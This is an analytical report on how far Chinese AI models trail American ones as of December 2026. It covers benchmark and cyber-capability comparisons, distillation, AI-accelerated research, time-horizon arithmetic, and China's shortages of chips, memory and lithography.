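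The institutes also ran ExploitBench, which gives a model 41 known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser and checks how far it gets towards a working attack. Shen (2026) reported in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that K3 scored 32.2 percent, while the top American models averaged 76.2 percent. The most serious result is being able to run any code on the target's machine. The American models achieved that on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, and K3 never did.

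These results show a large gap in capability, but that doesn't always mean a large gap in time. Two weeks earlier, CAISI had published ExploitBench scores of 40.7 for GPT-5.5 and 38.1 for Opus 4.8, not far above K3's. Both models were less than three months older than K3. American models had improved so fast at this skill that a model a few months behind scored less than half as much.

The comparison also favors the American models because the testers used versions that the public cannot get, with the developers' system-level safeguards switched off. K3's overall cyber rating is much less certain than the others because it is based only on ExploitBench.

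AISI's own estimate put GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model at hacking before K3, four to seven months behind American models. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6, from February 2026, on short cyber tasks but only Opus 4.5, from November 2025, on long simulated attacks.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the position in December

Moonshot's next model, K3.1 Pro, narrowed the general gap again. It is K3 with further training, and *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes much heavier use of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and its developer rewards success.

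In October, K3.1 Pro was three points behind Claude Opus 5.5 on the Intelligence Index. By 4 December, it trailed the top closed models by 11 to 12 points, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). The gap probably widened because of newer American models, though changes to the index's tests may account for some of the increase. On the steadier Progress Index, K3.1 Pro was 31 points behind the leader, Claude Fable 5.2, on 3 December, when Raschka put the gap at 93 days.

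The Progress Index also offers an early check on the forecasts. K3.1 Pro scored higher on it than Fable 5, which scaling01 rates about level with Mythos Preview. K3.1 Pro went on sale six and a half months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so China may have caught up with that model faster than the 8.6 to 11 months in the forecasts. This is only suggestive, because it combines two indexes whose results for K3 differed by about two months.

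The lag in cyber skills was longer. On 16 October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind the closed frontier on a cyber version of Epoch's index. The month before, Epoch had found a lag of about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly.

K3.1 Pro came out a week after the cyber estimate. On 8 December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that K3.1 Pro did about as well as Mythos 5, an Anthropic model from June, on three new simulated networks. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights in November, so the lag was roughly five months. Moonshot had deliberately reduced the model's ability to write working exploits before releasing it, so the company may be able to build a model that is better at hacking than the one AISI tested.

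The main backward-looking estimates are easier to compare side by side.

| Period or date | Measured by | Measure | Follower | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to 2025 | Epoch AI | ECI | Best Chinese model each day | 7 months on average (4 to 14) |
| January to May 2026 | Epoch AI | ECI | Best open-weight model each day | 4 months on average (6 on the stricter rule) |
| May 2026 | CAISI | 16 benchmarks | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
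| July 2026 | CAISI | 15 benchmarks | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | Cyber tests | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
| July 2026 | scaling01 | Intelligence Index | Kimi K3 | 1.2 to 1.6 months (trend lines: 2.9) |
| July 2026 | scaling01 | ECI, own calculation | Kimi K3 | 4.4 to 5.3 months (trend lines: 6.1) |
| October 2026 | Epoch AI | Cyber version of ECI | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| 3 December 2026 | Raschka | Progress Index | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |

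### Why the numbers disagree

Chinese models tend to do better on public tests than on private ones. Epoch AI reports this pattern for open-weight models generally, and thinks it is probably because their developers work harder to raise scores on public tests. Developers can do this without cheating, by training on thousands of tasks that resemble a well-known test but not on the test itself.

In CAISI's July results, GPT-5.5 led GLM-5.2 by much more on a private test than on a public one. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of programming problems, GPT-5.5 scored 81 percent and GLM-5.2 scored 75. On the private PortBench, the scores were 78 and 42. PortBench is harder, but that doesn't fully explain the wider gap, because GPT-5.5's odds of success were about 1.4 times GLM-5.2's on the public test and about five times on the private one. The tests also call for somewhat different skills,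 so some of the difference may have nothing to do with whether the problems were public.

Old tests can also hide a gap between models. GLM-5.2 and Mythos Preview both scored above 98 percent on one of CAISI's mathematics contests, which leaves almost no room for a difference in their scores. To deal with this, SemiAnalysis compares models on a different set of benchmarks for each period.

Testers must also decide how long a model may work. On PortBench and its hacking challenges, CAISI stops a model after a million tokens, counting some kinds of token for less than others. This limit hurts models that need more tokens to reach the same answer, and scaling01 thinks Chinese models generally do. A dollar limit would disadvantage Chinese models less, because their tokens are often cheaper. Both are sensible ways to test, one comparing models on equal tokens and the other on equal spending.

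The largest unknown is what American labs have built but not released. Nearly all these estimates use public launch dates, and Raschka and Epoch acknowledge that unreleased models could have reached the same scores earlier. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, 42 days before the announcement. If that version was as good as the announced one, counting from February lengthens the forward-looking gap from 11 months to more than 12 months.

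Unreleased models affect backward-looking gaps less directly. K3 was much less capable than Mythos Preview, so moving Mythos's date doesn't change how long ago American labs reached K3's level. The gap would be longer if OpenAI turned out to have finished GPT-5.3 Codex long before releasing it. Chinese labs also finish models before launch, so only the difference between the two countries' delays matters. scaling01 guesses that longer American safety testing could add about a month to the gap.

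Whether to count that month depends on the purpose of the comparison. Launch dates are the right measure of the commercial lead, because customers can't use unreleased models. A government worried about cyberattacks, or about AI speeding up AI research, should care more about the models that labs are already using internally.

### Is the gap growing?

The gap is much smaller than it was in May 2024, when it was 14 months. Since then it has widened and narrowed, and the evidence from 2026 doesn't show a steady trend in either direction.

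Raschka's figures for individual open-weight models vary. On the day their weights were released, Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind, DeepSeek's R1 130, Kimi K3 95 and Kimi K3.1 Pro 64. Epoch's estimate of the average lag for open models rose slightly, from three months for the period up to October 2025 to four months in early 2026. AISI's estimate of the lag in cyber skills fell from 6–10 months through most of 2025 to 4–7 months in July 2026, and by December AISI thought the lag had broadly held at that level.

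Forecasts of whether Chinese models will overtake American ones depend heavily on the index. In scaling01's trend lines, they did so in late 2027 on the Intelligence Index but never on the ECI, partly because Anthropic was gaining 25 ECI points a year and Moonshot about 14.

In June 2026, one such forecast, Dborin's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, extended the Intelligence Index trend and predicted that the gap between open and closed models would reach zero on the date in the title. On that date, Raschka measured the gap at 93 days. Dborin had also averaged the gap over 18 benchmarks and found it flat at just under five months, which has held up far better.

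As of December 2026, the best Chinese models appear to trail the best public American ones by three to five months in general ability and by five to seven months in cyber skills. The gap is probably somewhat longer if unreleased models are included.

The gap in capability can widen even if the lag in months stays the same. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated that open models were 4.4 months behind closed ones, based on their time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled human time, that it can complete with a 50% success rate. If closed models' time horizons double every 5.5 months, as Mozilla calculates, a 4.4-month lag means they can handle tasks 1.7 times as long as open models can. If they double every four months, which is scaling01's figure, the same lag means tasks 2.1 times as long. When the best closed model can manage a 12-hour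 task, the best open one would manage about seven hours in the first case and less than six in the second.

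## How followers catch up, and whether they can go on doing so

In February, Lambert (2026) estimated in *Open models in perpetual catch-up* that the best open models were about six months behind the best closed ones, and that this lag was holding steady. Many experts had expected the gap between American and Chinese models to grow, since American labs have far more money and computing power.

Lambert's tentative explanation is that extra compute brings diminishing returns. Suppose each step up in performance takes ten times as much compute as the last. A lab with ten times its rival's compute is one step ahead, and it stays one step ahead if both labs' compute grows at the same rate. Followers also save money by learning from the leader.

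### Why following is cheaper

Leaders pay for the experiments that fail as well as the ones that work. Followers can skip many of the failures, because the leaders' products show which approaches worked.

Followers can sometimes see the approach before the product exists. On 12 September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, a model that reasons at length before it answers. SemiAnalysis points out that OpenAI had already published a paper on rewarding a model for each step of its reasoning, and that its earlier hiring of the researcher Noam Brown also hinted at the approach. By mid-2024, every major lab was publishing research on giving models more computing time per answer. DeepSeek released R1, its own reasoning model, four months after o1-preview.

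Chinese labs also learn from each other. DeepSeek designed a form of attention, the part of a model that relates each token to the others, that needs less computation, and Z.ai and other Chinese labs adopted it, as Chan told Congress. Lambert thinks this open sharing gives Chinese labs an immense advantage, though he says it could end up making no difference in the long run. Secrets also spread in Silicon Valley when employees talk about work with friends at other companies, but more slowly and less completely.

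Researchers take what they know with them when they change jobs, so it matters where they work. According to Chan, Chinese researchers made up as much as half of those represented at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2022. That figure is four years old, and it doesn't separate people working in China from people working in the United States. A Beijing graduate who joins Anthropic adds to the American lead, but may later take years of experience to a competitor such as Moonshot. Dan Wang thinks American pay and compute still attract many Chinese researchers. If he is right, the United States probably benefits from much of China's training, though the conference figure doesn't measure how much.

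### SemiAnalysis's three eras

In August 2026, SemiAnalysis tried to measure whether followers are catching up faster. It split the history into three eras, each starting when a closed model became useful in a new way, and chose different tests for each. It ran most of the tests itself, set the best result in each era to 100 and averaged the scores with equal weights. Then it counted how long an open-weight model took to match the closed model that had started the era.

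| Era | Tests named | Closed model | Open model that matched it | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early scaling, 2022–2024 | GSM8K, HumanEval, TriviaQA, MMLU-Pro | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3.1 405B | About 17 months |
| Reasoning, 2024–2025 | AIME, Humanity's Last Exam | o1-preview | DeepSeek R1-0528 | 8.5 months |
| Agentic, since 2025 | Terminal-Bench 2.1, BrowseComp-Plus, τ³-banking, DeepSWE | Claude Opus 4.5 | Kimi K2.6 | 4.8 months |
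| Agentic, since 2025 | The same four | GPT-5.2 | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |

The 17 months run from March 2023, when OpenAI began selling GPT-3.5 Turbo to developers, to July 2024. The early-scaling tests were multiple-choice questions, word problems and small programming exercises. The reasoning tests included competition mathematics and obscure doctoral-level questions. The agentic tests were closer to paid work, such as fixing software or researching on the web.

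SemiAnalysis concludes that the time followers take to catch up has halved with each era, and calls the pattern "remarkably consistent". But three eras give only two halvings, and one of them depends on which closed model is used as the starting point. Kimi K2.6 took 56 percent as long to match Opus 4.5 as DeepSeek had taken to match o1-preview, while GLM-5.2 took 71 percent as long to match GPT-5.2. SemiAnalysis prefers Opus 4.5 because users found it more reliable, even though GPT-5.2 scored higher on the chosen tests.

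The early-scaling figure is even shakier. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and DeepSeek V3 nearly matched it that December, scoring 94.1 against 95.5. Counting from GPT-4o gives a closing time of about seven months, shorter than in the reasoning era. But OpenAI built GPT-4o mostly to be a cheaper and faster GPT-4, and counting from GPT-4's release in March 2023 gives 21 months. The evidence for a trend is weak if its starting value can be seven, 17 or 21 months.

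Llama 3.1 also came from Meta, so the 17 months measure how quickly one American company caught up with another, rather than how quickly another country caught up with the United States. The open models in the table's other rows are Chinese.

Closed models have been coming out faster as well. The leading labs released one every 213 days on average in the early-scaling era, every 120 days in the reasoning era and every 51 days in the agentic era. Dividing the closing times by these intervals shows that open models took 2.4 frontier releases to catch up in the early-scaling era, 2.2 in the reasoning era, and 2.9 or 3.6 in the agentic era. Each release may now be a smaller step, so the counts aren't perfectly comparable. Still, they fit Lambert's steady lag better than a gap that is about to disappear, even though open models now catch up in fewer days.

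The halving can't continue for long anyway. Two more eras would bring the closing time down to about five weeks, which leaves little time to train a large model.

SemiAnalysis describes three cycles in which one lab made an advance and the others copied it. Each began with an American model. If American companies keep starting new cycles, they can keep a lead even though Chinese companies copy each advance quickly. The lead would be in more danger if a long time passed without a new kind of advance, as happened after GPT-4, when open models caught up with a frontier that was barely moving.

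SemiAnalysis also warns against taking its scores too literally. Kimi K3 beats Claude Fable 5 on the firm's composite score, but the firm's staff still prefer Fable for daily work.

American companies may spend longer on safety testing, which would make Chinese ones look quicker than they are, but SemiAnalysis argues that such delays are nothing new. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it. If Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February 2026, it waited only 114 days before releasing Fable to the public.

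### What distillation can and cannot copy

Followers can also train their models on a stronger model's answers, a method called distillation. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that this appeals to companies short of compute because they can reuse the result of one expensive query repeatedly.

*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. Reuters found that distillation had spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use. In a November 2024 paper, for example, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turning them into 10,750 bilingual examples to train one of Alibaba's Qwen models. In April 2025, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o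 to produce training material in languages other than Chinese.

These documents are good evidence that Chinese developers routinely use the outputs of American models, but weaker evidence about how Moonshot or DeepSeek built their best models. The examples mostly concern smaller models with narrower purposes, and the researchers described their methods openly. A company that distilled a flagship model in breach of an American lab's terms would have strong reason not to publish its methods.

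Distillation works best for skills that show up in the teacher's answers. It can't reproduce everything a leading model can do, and the student still needs a lot of computing power. Lambert thinks distillation matters less than it used to, because developers now rely more on reinforcement learning, and copying finished answers is a poor substitute for the student's own practice. But a stronger model can still help by judging the student's attempts, which scaling01 also counts as distillation.

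A student model also can't learn from outputs its teacher withholds. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests this may explain K3's poor hacking results, since Anthropic's safeguards block requests for advanced attacks. That is plausible, but Moonshot may instead have put less effort into hacking, which none of its 35 published benchmarks tested. K3.1 Pro did much better on simulated networks a few months later, so the weakness wasn't permanent.

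### How much of China's progress it explains

A US official told Reuters that the government considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of training K3 on the best outputs of Anthropic's Fable. In September 2026, American authorities accused Chinese companies more broadly of distilling on an industrial scale.

American and Chinese officials had already discussed the matter in Chengdu in July. The Americans warned that some of the collection could amount to theft of intellectual property. Chinese officials replied that distillation is a standard technique and said they were open to acting against actual theft, but made no concrete commitments. Distillation is not illegal in itself, and developers in many countries use it, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competitors.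 Beijing's published policies encourage Chinese companies to distil models for use in industry, but do not specify American ones.

Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations told Reuters that distillation was only one factor, alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Chan agrees, and points out that American researchers recognise the innovations in Chinese labs' published papers. Moonshot, for instance, developed a form of attention that lets a model take in up to a million tokens at once with much less memory and computation, and a lab can't get a design like that by collecting another model's answers.

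Fable 5 had been out for only 37 days when Moonshot launched K3. Its outputs could have improved K3 in the last stages of training, but they could hardly have shaped the long initial stage, in which a model acquires most of its general knowledge. Moonshot could have used older Claude models over a longer period.

scaling01 looked for signs of large-scale distillation in the pace of progress. Since some time between August and October 2025, Chinese labs' scores on the Intelligence Index have risen faster than American labs' scores, although the American labs had more compute and better models to work with. Distillation could produce that pattern. So could extra practice on public tests, the ordinary advantages of following, or luck, and scaling01 doesn't claim to know how much each contributed.

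The US government is probably right that distillation has narrowed the gap, but it has not made public the evidence for its stronger claim that distillation is the main cause. A follower that relied on distillation alone would have trouble surpassing the model it learned from. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that too much distillation could discourage original work and leave developers waiting for other companies' breakthroughs.

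### What happened when American labs resisted

OpenAI and Anthropic have been strengthening their safeguards against distillation, which gives some idea of what happens when followers lose access to it. Z.ai planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November 2026. On 26 November, The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported that the model was behind schedule, citing a person familiar with the matter who said that more effective safeguards were partly to blame.

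On 23 November, Z.ai released GLM-5.4 in place of GLM-5.5, which has roughly three trillion parameters. GLM-5.4 is a quarter of that size and builds on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. Z.ai says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models with two to three trillion.

If this account is right, Z.ai still depended on American outputs to finish its best model, which supports Washington's view. But the account comes from one anonymous person, and delays of a few weeks are common in this industry. Google's Gemini 3.5 Pro was reportedly months late without any such obstacle. GLM-5.4 also suggests that a company that can't train the model it wanted may find another way to improve.

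Z.ai had hoped to finish GLM-5.5 by the end of the year. The same source said that new US limits on rented computing could push the launch into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Those limits took effect in the same month as the reported delay, so it will be hard to tell how much of any slowdown in 2027 comes from the safeguards and how much from the loss of chips.

### AI that speeds up AI research

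Followers might no longer be able to catch up if the leader's models became good enough to speed up the leader's own research. Anthropic's case for acting quickly rests on this possibility, called recursive self-improvement.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, looked for this effect inside Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on eleven weeks of work there, including about fifteen staff interviews and a review of internal data. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration.

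Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before since October 2025. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't judge how well it supports the conclusion.

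Much of the acceleration shows up only in models the public can't use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that with public models alone, one could argue that there was a single jump at Mythos and otherwise no change of pace. Adding newer internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. METR also saw no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration, though Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding too.

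Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress in October 2026, according to Decrypt, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company attributed the unusually good results of Gemini 4 Argon to more compute and organisational investment.

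A few weeks later, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The two statements are compatible. If each advance is harder to find than the last, a lab may need more and more help from AI just to keep improving at the same rate. But October's report is the better guide to how fast Google was moving, because an index tracked over time is stronger evidence than an executive's remark in an interview.

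Epoch AI adds that the acceleration it has measured is concentrated in programming and mathematics. Those subjects are well suited to reinforcement learning because computers can check the answers. Progress in other skills may not have sped up as much.

Simple arithmetic shows what should have happened to the gap if only the leader had accelerated. Suppose the follower is L months behind when the leader starts to move s times as fast, while the follower keeps to the old pace. After T months, once T is greater than L, the lag is

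T − (T − L) / s

If the leader had doubled its speed in October 2025, a six-month lag would have grown to nine months by October 2026. With a 1.4-fold speedup, METR's lower figure, it would have grown to nearly eight. Even a three-month lag would have grown to 7.5 months in the first case and 5.6 in the second. The lag would not have grown at first, because the follower would still have been matching the progress the leader made before speeding up.

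In December 2026, the best Chinese models were about three to five months behind in general ability. Chinese labs therefore seem to have sped up too, by roughly as much as American ones. Part of Anthropic's acceleration shows only in unreleased models, so the gap between released models may widen. But there is little sign that being ahead helps American labs pull further ahead, even after a year in which Anthropic's research apparently moved twice as fast.

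One reason may be that followers also get help from AI. K3 matched Fable 5 at writing kernels for AI chips, and Moonshot can use it for that as freely as Anthropic can use Claude. If a follower gets the same help as the leader but three months later, it stays three months behind.

Compute could break that pattern. A lab needs chips to run thousands of copies of a model as research assistants, and more chips to test the ideas they produce, so two labs with equally good models could progress at very different speeds if one has more chips. The self-reinforcing lead that Anthropic describes is most plausible if American companies have both the better model and far more chips to run it on.

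### What six months is worth

The same lag in months means a larger gap in capability when time horizons double faster, and METR's newest estimate of the doubling rate is faster than the ones Mozilla and scaling01 used. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), estimates that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours.

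If horizons double every d months, a leader g months ahead can manage tasks 2^(g/d) times as long as the follower can. With a doubling time of 3.6 months and a six-month lag, the leader's tasks are about 3.2 times as long. When the leader can manage 27-hour tasks, the follower can manage tasks of about eight and a half hours.

In January 2026, METR (2026) put the doubling time over its whole record at 196.5 days, or about six and a half months. At that pace, the same six-month lag would leave a follower behind by a factor of only 1.9. If AI-assisted research cut the doubling time to two months, the factor would be eight, and the follower would manage only tasks of less than three and a half hours.

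| Lag | Doubling every 6.5 months | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.4 times | 1.8 times | 2.8 times |
| 6 months | 1.9 times | 3.2 times | 8 times |
| 9 months | 2.6 times | 5.7 times | 23 times |

A company three months behind when horizons double every two months has almost as large a disadvantage as one six months behind when they double every 3.6 months. So if doubling sped up that much, Chinese labs could halve the number of months they trail by and still be about as far behind in what their models can do.

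These factors are more reliable than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. Such an error would affect the leader's and follower's horizons equally, so the ratio between them would not change. Changing the 3.6-month doubling time by 10 percent in either direction keeps the six-month factor between about 2.9 and 3.6.

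Doubling a task's length doesn't always add the same amount of difficulty, though. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) compared 26 models on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI barely rises between tasks that take people two minutes and those that take 30. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours. Outside that two-to-30-minute range, difficulty rises fairly steadily with each doubling. Today's best models can do tasks much longer than 30 minutes, so a factor of 3.2 now represents a real difference in ability.

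The larger doubt is whether the tests resemble real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons extrapolated from METR's data with records of how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best models on 1 September, the extrapolation gave 26.7 hours, while OpenAI's central estimate was about 12 minutes.

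Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. If that holds elsewhere, a six-month lag leaves a Chinese lab much less far behind in messy, everyday research than the factor of 3.2 suggests. The full factor applies to well-defined tasks with checkable answers, which include much programming and some of the most dangerous kinds of hacking.

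## Whether China's shortage of AI chips will last

The forecast of a lasting American lead rests largely on China's shortage of chips. In his essay for the Hoover Institution, Dan Wang says the United States has roughly seven times as much compute as China and that the gap is widening. Public data broadly support both claims, although one reasonable way of counting gives a ratio of 14 to one.

### How big the gap is

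Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that since 2022, 72 percent of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself. The estimate draws on customs records and domestic production. The ratio is about 7.2 to one, almost exactly Wang's figure.

The gap looks much bigger when Epoch counts chips by owner. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and their share had been falling. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned more than 70 percent, or about 14 times as much. Google alone owned about a quarter of the world's total.

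Smuggling probably explains much of the difference, since the ownership figures leave out smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate that smugglers had brought China the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips by the end of 2025, about 3 percent of the world's stock. Adding those chips raises China's share to 8 or 9 percent and lowers the ratio to about eight.

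China also looks stronger when its chips are measured by electricity. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* uses Epoch's ownership data to put China's share at about 11 percent in gigawatts, roughly twice its share of computing power. Chips in China therefore do about half as much computing per watt as the world average. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats Epoch's data on Chinese computing clusters as lower bounds, because they cover only verified systems and China discloses little.

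None of these figures measures how much compute a particular lab can use. Epoch assigns rented chips to the company that owns them, so Anthropic and OpenAI, which rent nearly all their chips, barely appear. Nvidia chips that a Chinese lab rents in Malaysia don't count toward China's total either.

Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power of chips sold worldwide has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the American stock has grown at that rate, it was the size of China's current stock, a seventh of its own present size, ln(7) / ln(2.5) = 2.1 years ago. China would then be about two years behind in compute, but even Wang puts it only six to nine months behind in models. Either Chinese labs need much less compute to follow than American labs need to lead, or they can use considerably more compute than the national totals suggest.

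### What the figures count

Epoch AI measures computing power in H100-equivalents, as its *AI Chip Owners* explains. It divides the number of 8-bit calculations a chip can do per second by the number an H100 can do, then multiplies by the number of chips. A million chips, each 2.3 times as fast as an H100, count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

Performance per chip matters more than the number of chips in Epoch AI's comparison of Nvidia with Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer.

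| Epoch AI's median estimates | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2025 | 800,000 | 4.5 million |
| Chips, 2026 | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| H100-equivalents, 2026 | 880,000 | 23 million |
| H100-equivalents per chip, 2026 | 0.6 | 3.9 |

Huawei will make a quarter as many chips as Nvidia in 2026, but they will provide less than 4 percent as much computing power. Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's range, the figure is only 6 percent. Epoch also estimates that Broadcom, another American supplier, shipped chips for Google equivalent to 2 million Nvidia H100s in the third quarter of 2026 alone, more than twice the computing power Huawei will produce all year.

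These figures measure what the chips could do at full speed. Some chips are still in transit or have no data centre yet, and even installed chips sit idle much of the time while data is moved to them. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that a large Huawei site in Inner Mongolia has 81,000 H100-equivalents, based on the buildings' capacity multiplied by a reported rack occupancy of about 76 percent. The site has 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

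Nvidia's software keeps its chips busier, so the gap in training is probably wider than it looks on paper. For inference, H100-equivalents may understate the performance of Huawei's chips, because producing text one token at a time often depends more on how fast a chip can read its memory than on how fast it can calculate. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei's best 2026 chip, the Ascend 950DT, costs about $20,000, half as much as Nvidia's B300. At those prices, the Huawei chip provides less than a third as much computing power per dollar as the B300, but the same memory speed per dollar.

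### Lithography and fabrication

Lithography machines print circuits onto discs of silicon called wafers. The most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet light, and export controls keep them out of China. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, has to use older machines and print the finest patterns in several passes. Each extra pass takes time, costs money and creates another chance for error. Epoch doesn't expect China to produce its own advanced machines until after 2030.

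SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors, the switches that do the calculating, into a square millimetre. The process that Taiwan's TSMC uses for Nvidia's newest chips fits about 224 million. SMIC's next process should fit only about 20 percent more than its current one, and TSMC is improving too, so Epoch expects TSMC's two-to-one lead to last through 2030.

Huawei could make up for this with bigger pieces of silicon, but more of them would fail. If defects fall evenly across a wafer, the share of working pieces, or yield, is

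Y = e^(−D × A)

where D is the number of defects per square millimetre and A is the area of each piece. Epoch gives the example of a phone chip of 137 square millimetres with a 70 percent yield. At the same defect rate, a piece of 800 square millimetres, close to the largest anyone can make, would yield 12 percent.

The formula helps explain why Huawei used smaller pieces of silicon in this year's chip. Its 2025 chip, the Ascend 910C, used two pieces of about 665 square millimetres each, and the new Ascend 950 uses two of about 400. At the defect rate in Epoch's example, that change would raise the yield from 18 percent to 35 percent. Huawei could use the bigger pieces in 2025 partly because TSMC had reportedly made many of them. According to Epoch, Huawei bought about $500 million of TSMC wafers through a shell company in 2024, in breach of the export controls.

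The smaller pieces have a cost. The 950DT does half as many calculations per second as an H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022.

### Memory

For now, Huawei's worst shortage is of high-bandwidth memory. Chinese companies had stockpiled more than 10 million stacks from foreign suppliers before the United States restricted sales in December 2024. Epoch expects Huawei to use up its share in 2026.

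Half of Huawei's 1.5 million chips this year are 950PRs, which probably use a slower and more plentiful kind of memory. Huawei designed the 950PR for the stage of inference when a model processes a request, which needs less memory speed than generating the answer. Another 430,000 chips are older 910Cs with stockpiled or smuggled memory. Only about 240,000 combine Huawei's newest design with Chinese high-bandwidth memory, and another 80,000 have the same design with smuggled memory. Epoch calls its smuggling figures highly speculative.

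CXMT, China's largest memory maker, is expanding quickly. SemiAnalysis expects it to start 30,000 wafers a month for high-bandwidth memory by the end of 2026, up from 5,000 at the end of 2025, and 100,000 a month by the end of 2028. Epoch estimates that if Huawei had to rely on Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone, it could make about a million H100-equivalents in 2028, compared with nearly 100 million for Nvidia.

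More memory would only partly close Huawei's gap with Nvidia, because Nvidia also gets more computing power out of each gigabyte. If Huawei's supply is limited to Chinese-made memory, Nvidia has about 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory in 2026 and 2.7 times as much computing power per gigabyte, which together give it nearly 200 times as much computing power. By 2028, Epoch expects Nvidia's advantage to shrink to 11 times in memory but grow to nine times in computing power per gigabyte, which would still give it about 100 times as much computing power. Chip fabrication would then limit Huawei again.

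Even a huge smuggling operation wouldn't close that gap. Epoch considered a scenario in which Huawei smuggles ten times as much memory in 2028 as Chinese suppliers could provide, at a cost of more than $40 billion, and estimated that Huawei's output would still be only 11 percent of Nvidia's.

### Software and larger systems

Developers need software to divide a job among thousands of chips and keep them all working. Huawei's software, CANN, is years behind Nvidia's CUDA. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but couldn't complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, so it went back to Nvidia's chips.

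Software may be the easiest bottleneck for China to remove, since improving it doesn't require machines that China is barred from buying. Nvidia improved CUDA by working with demanding customers who found its faults. Chinese labs could do the same for Huawei's software, and they have a strong incentive because they can't get enough Nvidia chips. But Epoch notes that they still choose Nvidia chips when they can get them.

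Huawei also compensates for weak chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 chips, compared with 72 in Nvidia's standard rack, and by the end of 2026 Huawei plans to ship a system that links 8,192. In a network that large, chips far apart have to share connections, so performance depends on keeping related work close together. Huawei hasn't published the measurements needed to tell how well this works.

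### Huawei's output and its plans for 2027

Estimates of China's AI chip output vary widely, mostly because they treat foreign parts differently. IFP, a Washington think tank, calculated that a million chips, nearly all Nvidia H200s, would provide about four times as much computing power as China's own 2026 production. An H200 does about as many calculations per second as an H100, so this implies Chinese production of roughly 250,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch's estimate of 880,000 is much higher, but it includes chips that Huawei built with imported memory.

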